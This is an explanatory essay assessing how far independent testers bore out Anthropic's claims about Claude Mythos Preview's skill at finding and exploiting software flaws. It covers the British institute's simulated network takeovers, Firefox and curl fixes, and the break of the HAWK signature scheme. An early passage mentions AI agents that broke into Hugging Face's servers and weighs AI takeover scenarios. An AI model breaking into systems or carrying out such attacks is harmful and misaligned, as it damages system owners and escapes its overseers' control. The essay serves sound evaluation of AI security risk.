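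These proofs settle an important part of the argument about capability. Language models now produce correct answers to questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. That is true whether or not the process counts as reasoning, which Bender and Hanna denied when they compared the models to fortune-telling toys. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, so these proofs were not isolated strokes of luck.

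Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how many attempts failed, what the work cost or how much people helped. A checked proof doesn't show those details, but they matter to anyone who wants to know how soon other laboratories could do the same.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. A model can make thousands of attempts, a computer can reject the failures, and failed attempts harm nobody. Some hacking is similar, because the attacker finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. Cryptography is even closer to mathematics, since a new mathematical result can itself weaken a cipher, which is why the discoveries of December 2026 worried governments. Most of the steps in a story about AI taking control of the world would instead require a model to deceive or outmanoeuvre people who can respond, often with no second chance and no quick way to tell whether the plan was working.

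The proofs also came from models doing what people had asked, so they aren't evidence about whether a model would pursue aims of its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 are far more relevant to that question.

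## A warning that outsiders tested: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it would not release it to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. About fifty organisations got access instead. Over the next seven months a government institute, a browser maker, a security firm and the maintainers of a widely used free program tested the model or checked what it had found, which is more outside checking than most warnings about AI have had.

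### What Anthropic claimed

In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It said that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said the model had found nearly all of them without human steering.

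Anthropic also said that Mythos Preview was substantially ahead of the company's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, but expected that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread to other developers.

Anthropic's third claim was that it had to withhold the model. Attackers could use Mythos Preview as easily as defenders, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. It gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners, as well as more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software, and offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic's safety policy did not require any of this.

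*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later explained that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits, which are working attacks, and combine those into a complete break-in. Its ability to find flaws was less of a worry. Many of the outside results concern only finding flaws, so they don't test Anthropic's main worry directly.

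### The evidence on the first day

Anthropic's researchers published their own results with the announcement, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They reported that the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The successful attempt cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand, which together cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen lesser findings. The researchers gave both figures and warned that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight.

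In a test on an old version of the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 built a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times, or in 72% of its attempts. The new model was clearly better at building exploits, but its 72% success rate depended heavily on two unusually useful bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. It relied on them nearly every time, and when Anthropic removed them, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. The test also left out some of Firefox's defences.

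The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws was partly a projection. Outside contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the other reports were as good, there would be thousands of serious flaws. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, relayed a complaint from the site Tom's Hardware that fewer than 200 reports were too few to support this estimate.

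Anthropic had been sending the most severe findings to the reviewers first, so the 198 were not a random sample, and the rest could easily have been worse. If the sample had been random, it was large enough to put the 89% within about four or five points of the true figure.

Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic could not safely describe the others. For some of them it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had that text in April. This prevents a company from inventing its findings afterwards, but it doesn't show how many other findings were wrong.

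### The doubts in April

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Observer that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing automated tools. She was mostly right. Anthropic had no overall false-positive rate for the thousands of flaws, and it gave a single example of a comparison, noting that automated tools had run one faulty line of code in the video software FFmpeg five million times without detecting the problem. The security blog flyingpenguin, in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, added that the model's 244-page system card contained no count of the flaws.

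Khlaaf also thought that withholding the model helped Anthropic's "safety first" image, because the company could present not releasing it, even in a limited way for independent evaluation, as a public service. By June she was calling the announcement "a marketing post", according to the AI Now Institute.

Other critics disputed that the ability was new. Newport pointed out that Anthropic had said almost the same thing about Opus 4.6, which had found more than 500 exploitable flaws. On a well-known security benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. The gain looks modest, although the new model failed about half as often.

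Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", a charge he had reason to make as the head of its main rival, OpenAI. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that he had also said OpenAI was finding "similar results to Anthropic" with its own coding model, which undermined the charge. Altman could consistently hold that the ability was real and that Anthropic was exploiting it for publicity, but anyone who cited him as evidence that Mythos Preview was weak had misunderstood his position.

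Not every independent observer was suspicious. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

### Whether withholding the model was expensive

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued two days after the announcement that Anthropic's caution meant giving up a lot of revenue, which it had decided wasn't worth the risk. The company's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion about three months later. Wiblin took this as a sign of how useful the previous model had become, and inferred that a much stronger one would probably raise annual revenue to hundreds of billions.

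Critics of this argument replied that Wiblin did not explain where "hundreds of billions" came from. They also argued that revenue is a poor guide to a model's usefulness if AI companies sell it below cost. Finally, they said Anthropic may have had a model that wasn't ready to sell, and describing its powers would then have been a good way to impress investors before a share sale.

Anthropic released a successor to the public on 9 June, so the delay lasted nine weeks. If general release would have immediately doubled annual revenue from $30 billion, the company gave up roughly $5 billion ($30 billion × 9/52). If it would have raised annual revenue to $200 billion, the loss was about $29 billion, but no company could find that many customers, or the computers to serve them, overnight. The $5 billion estimate is more plausible, and it would still be a large amount to give up.

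Limiting access to Mythos Preview would have been a much smaller sacrifice if Anthropic was short of computing power, as some people suspected, because it could not have served everyone who wanted the model anyway. The price it set for use after the free credits ran out was five times that of an Opus model, which suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. But a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free usage to people who fix software, when it could have sold that capacity to the highest bidders.

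Even a large sacrifice would be weak evidence of the model's ability because, as with OpenAI's pauses, a company with a disappointing model could have done the same and lost almost nothing. Wiblin's argument is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than of the model's ability, and only for readers who already accept that the model was as strong as Anthropic said.

### What the British institute found

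AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, had tested earlier models in the same way. In April it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, which require a model to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

These tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

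The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and it began with access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether well-defended ones were at risk. These findings support a much narrower claim than Wiblin's, who had told his listeners that Anthropic had built an AI that "can break into almost any computer on Earth".

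Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with such equipment. Its results were still improving when it reached the institute's limit on how much text it could process.

In May AISI tested a newer version of the same model. The table combines its results from both months.

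| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The success on "Cooling Tower" is more convincing evidence of improvement, because no model had finished it before.

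OpenAI had caught up with the first version almost as quickly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in a separate comparison on expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The Decoder noted that the gap between the top two was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 had at first finished the 32-step attack in only 2 of 10 attempts, though AISI's later account puts the number at 3.

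XBOW, which sells automated attack testing, had ten experts try Mythos Preview. They called it "a major advance" and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. The model was weaker at judging which findings mattered in practice. An agent based on GPT-5.5, given more time, often did as well or better for less money, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

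### 271 fixes in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, tried an early version of Mythos Preview on its own code. On 21 April it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 flaws that the model had found. Its earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla judged Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the best human security researchers, whose work Mozilla had studied for years. It also said it had seen no flaw that an elite human could not have found.

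This is strong evidence because Mozilla had to act on each finding. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and a company would be unlikely to make them work long days for weeks to promote someone else's product. They would also have noticed a large number of false reports. Mozilla had tried earlier models, such as GPT-4, and found that they raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale.

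But comparing 271 with 22 exaggerates the difference between the two models. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla said it succeeded because the models had become much more capable and its engineers had become much better at using them. The engineers had built a system that made a model prove each suspected bug with a working test case, discarded duplicates and sent the rest to the right people. This system already worked when Mythos Preview arrived, so the new model benefited from what they had learned using the old one.

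Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, having fixed 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Here is where they came from:

| Source of the fix | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Other methods, such as feeding the browser random input | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

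Mythos Preview therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the month's fixes. Mozilla published no comparison with Opus 4.6 run through the same system on the same code for the same time, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the model.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Ordinary browsing can trigger a high-rated bug, but an attacker usually needs to combine several such bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection and take over a computer. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to test whether an attacker could use a bug. Its logs also contained many failed attempts by the models to escape from Firefox's protected area by a route that its engineers had closed some years earlier. So the Firefox results strongly support the claim that Mythos Preview could find flaws, but they are weaker evidence that it could carry out the full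 attacks that worried Anthropic most.

### One flaw in curl

A few weeks later Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, reported a very different experience. Curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and it has more than twenty billion installations across phones, cars, televisions and servers. Anthropic had offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but he never received it, so someone else ran the model on curl's code and sent him the report on 6 May.

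The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg's team spent several hours reviewing them and agreed with one, which they rated low severity. Three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg concluded that the hype so far had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that the model found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had.

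Stenberg's criticism of the hype became better known than his praise for AI tools. In the same post, he wrote that these tools were significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser, and that projects which hadn't used them would probably find a huge number of flaws. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for a dozen or more security flaws. He complained that Mythos Preview was not special, which is a criticism of its lead over other tools rather than its ability to find flaws.

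Stenberg's result is limited evidence about that lead. Earlier AI tools had already removed the easier bugs from curl, so Mythos may have found little because there was little left to find, not because it is weak. Stenberg pointed this out and added that he could speak for only one program. His report also came from an initial scan, while Anthropic had made about a thousand attempts on OpenBSD to get its best result.

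But the curl results are a useful correction to the Firefox results. Mozilla had a specialised system, a large staff and close cooperation with Anthropic. Stenberg got what a typical project might get, a report from someone else's scan, and four of its five main claims were wrong. Anthropic had said it wanted to protect small critical projects like his, among others.

### How many of the thousands were real

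In May Anthropic published the kind of figure that Khlaaf had asked for. It had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. Anthropic reported that 90.6% of the flaws checked were real and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating.

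The false-positive rate was therefore 9.4%, which is low for a tool of this kind. The model was much less reliable at rating how serious the flaws were. In April the reviewers had agreed with its exact rating in 89% of cases, but that first sample overstated its accuracy. More than a third of the findings it called high or critical now turned out to be less serious or not real.

The claim of "thousands" still holds after this correction, but only as an estimate. The reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws. If the remaining findings are confirmed at the same rate, the total will be nearly 3,900.

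The security expert Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about these figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Both complaints have some basis, because outsiders can't examine a flaw until someone has fixed it, and fixes have been slow. According to the security company VulnCheck, only 9.8% of the findings had reached the software's maintainers five months after the announcement, and the maintainers had fixed 202. Anthropic blamed the time humans need to check each report. A model can produce findings far faster than people can confirm them, so a low number of patches doesn't mean the findings are false.

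### A signature scheme withdrawn in July

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. This took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, according to Anthropic's July account.

Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of steps an attack needs. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore does much more than halve an attacker's work, making the attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

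HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. This answers several of the doubts from April, because the result didn't depend on Anthropic's own ratings, a projection from a sample, or a network without defenders. The withdrawal doesn't show how much the researcher contributed, and the result was a single success that Anthropic chose to publish. But many capable people had already tried to break HAWK without finding this attack.

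### What happened to curl by November

In the posts he collected with *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg wrote that invented AI reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that curl's maintainers now faced a harder problem, a flood of accurate ones. All of the hundreds of reports they had received in the past few months had involved AI. The maintainers were so worn out that they stopped accepting security reports for the whole of July. In October they began handling all but the most serious reports in public, hoping that other people would help.

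On 15 September Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years. She had found it with a new Anthropic service called OSS Scanner. Stenberg's team rated its severity high, which it had done only twice since 2021, and moved its next release up to 14 October to fix it. In principle an attacker could use the flaw to run code on somebody else's computer, but Stenberg thought this would be extremely difficult in practice and that a crash was much more likely.

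Anthropic doesn't say which model the scanner uses, and by September it had newer models than Mythos Preview, so it is unclear whether Mythos Preview found the flaw. If the flaw was already in the code in May, the discovery may even count against Mythos Preview, whose scan of curl that month reported no flaw of this kind. Either way, the discovery weakens one possible reading of Stenberg's first post, that curl had few serious flaws left for AI to find.

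The curl project then signed up for the scanner, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed security flaws in one email. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

| Claims | Number checked | Real problem of some kind | Held up to closer checking |
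|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on many projects, May | 1,752 | 91% | 62% were high or critical |
| Mythos Preview on curl, May | 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 was a security flaw |
| Anthropic's scanner on curl, November | 45 | 41 of 45 | 5 of 45 were security flaws |

In the November scan, 91% of the scanner's reports identified real problems, but 89% of the security flaws it claimed were not security flaws. Promoters and critics could each accurately cite the figure that suits them. The 89% figure is a little harsh, because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a security flaw, and the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 claimed flaws as low severity. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

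### Whether each claim was right

The claim about the model's ability was largely right. AISI, Mozilla and XBOW examined it separately, and each found a clear advance over earlier models. The comparison with "all but the most skilled humans" is harder to confirm because nobody gave the model and human experts the same task under the same conditions. Mozilla's opinion supports the comparison for finding flaws, but the evidence on attacks comes from networks that nobody was defending.

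The claimed lead was real but short. In April, no other model AISI had tested could finish its 32-step attack, but by May GPT-5.5 could. Schneier said it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. That goes too far about Opus 4.6 but is nearly true of GPT-5.5, especially for customers who care about cost. Anthropic had predicted that others would soon catch up. Logan Graham, who leads its testing for Project Glasswing, said that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer models.

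The least certain question is whether Anthropic needed to withhold the model, because nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't. If attackers never got hold of Mythos Preview, we would expect no disasters whether the precaution was essential or unnecessary. The programmers who fixed the millennium bug had the same difficulty proving that their work had mattered.

There was a good case for caution in April. The model could carry out long attacks on weak networks, many real networks are weak, and almost none of the flaws it had found had been patched. Khlaaf's objection that Anthropic had avoided independent evaluation was fair when she made it, but AISI has since partly met that objection by testing the model, which a company can allow without releasing it to the public.

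The delay probably achieved less than Anthropic hoped. It was meant to let defenders fix their software before similar models became common, but GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks. Mozilla used the time well, but most open-source maintainers could not, because the great majority of the findings still hadn't reached them by September. Sending more reports faster would not have solved this, since volunteer maintainers such as curl's were exhausted.

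The company's next releases also suggest that it wanted a delay rather than a permanent ban. According to the website mythos.one, Anthropic released two models on 9 June: Claude Fable 5, which passes high-risk requests to a weaker model, and Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions and is for trusted partners. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called Fable 5 the best model then available to the public. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output, so the June release fits its stated reason for waiting. The timing also fits the commercial explanations, because a company that needed nine weeks to finish a product or get more computers would have followed much the same timetable.
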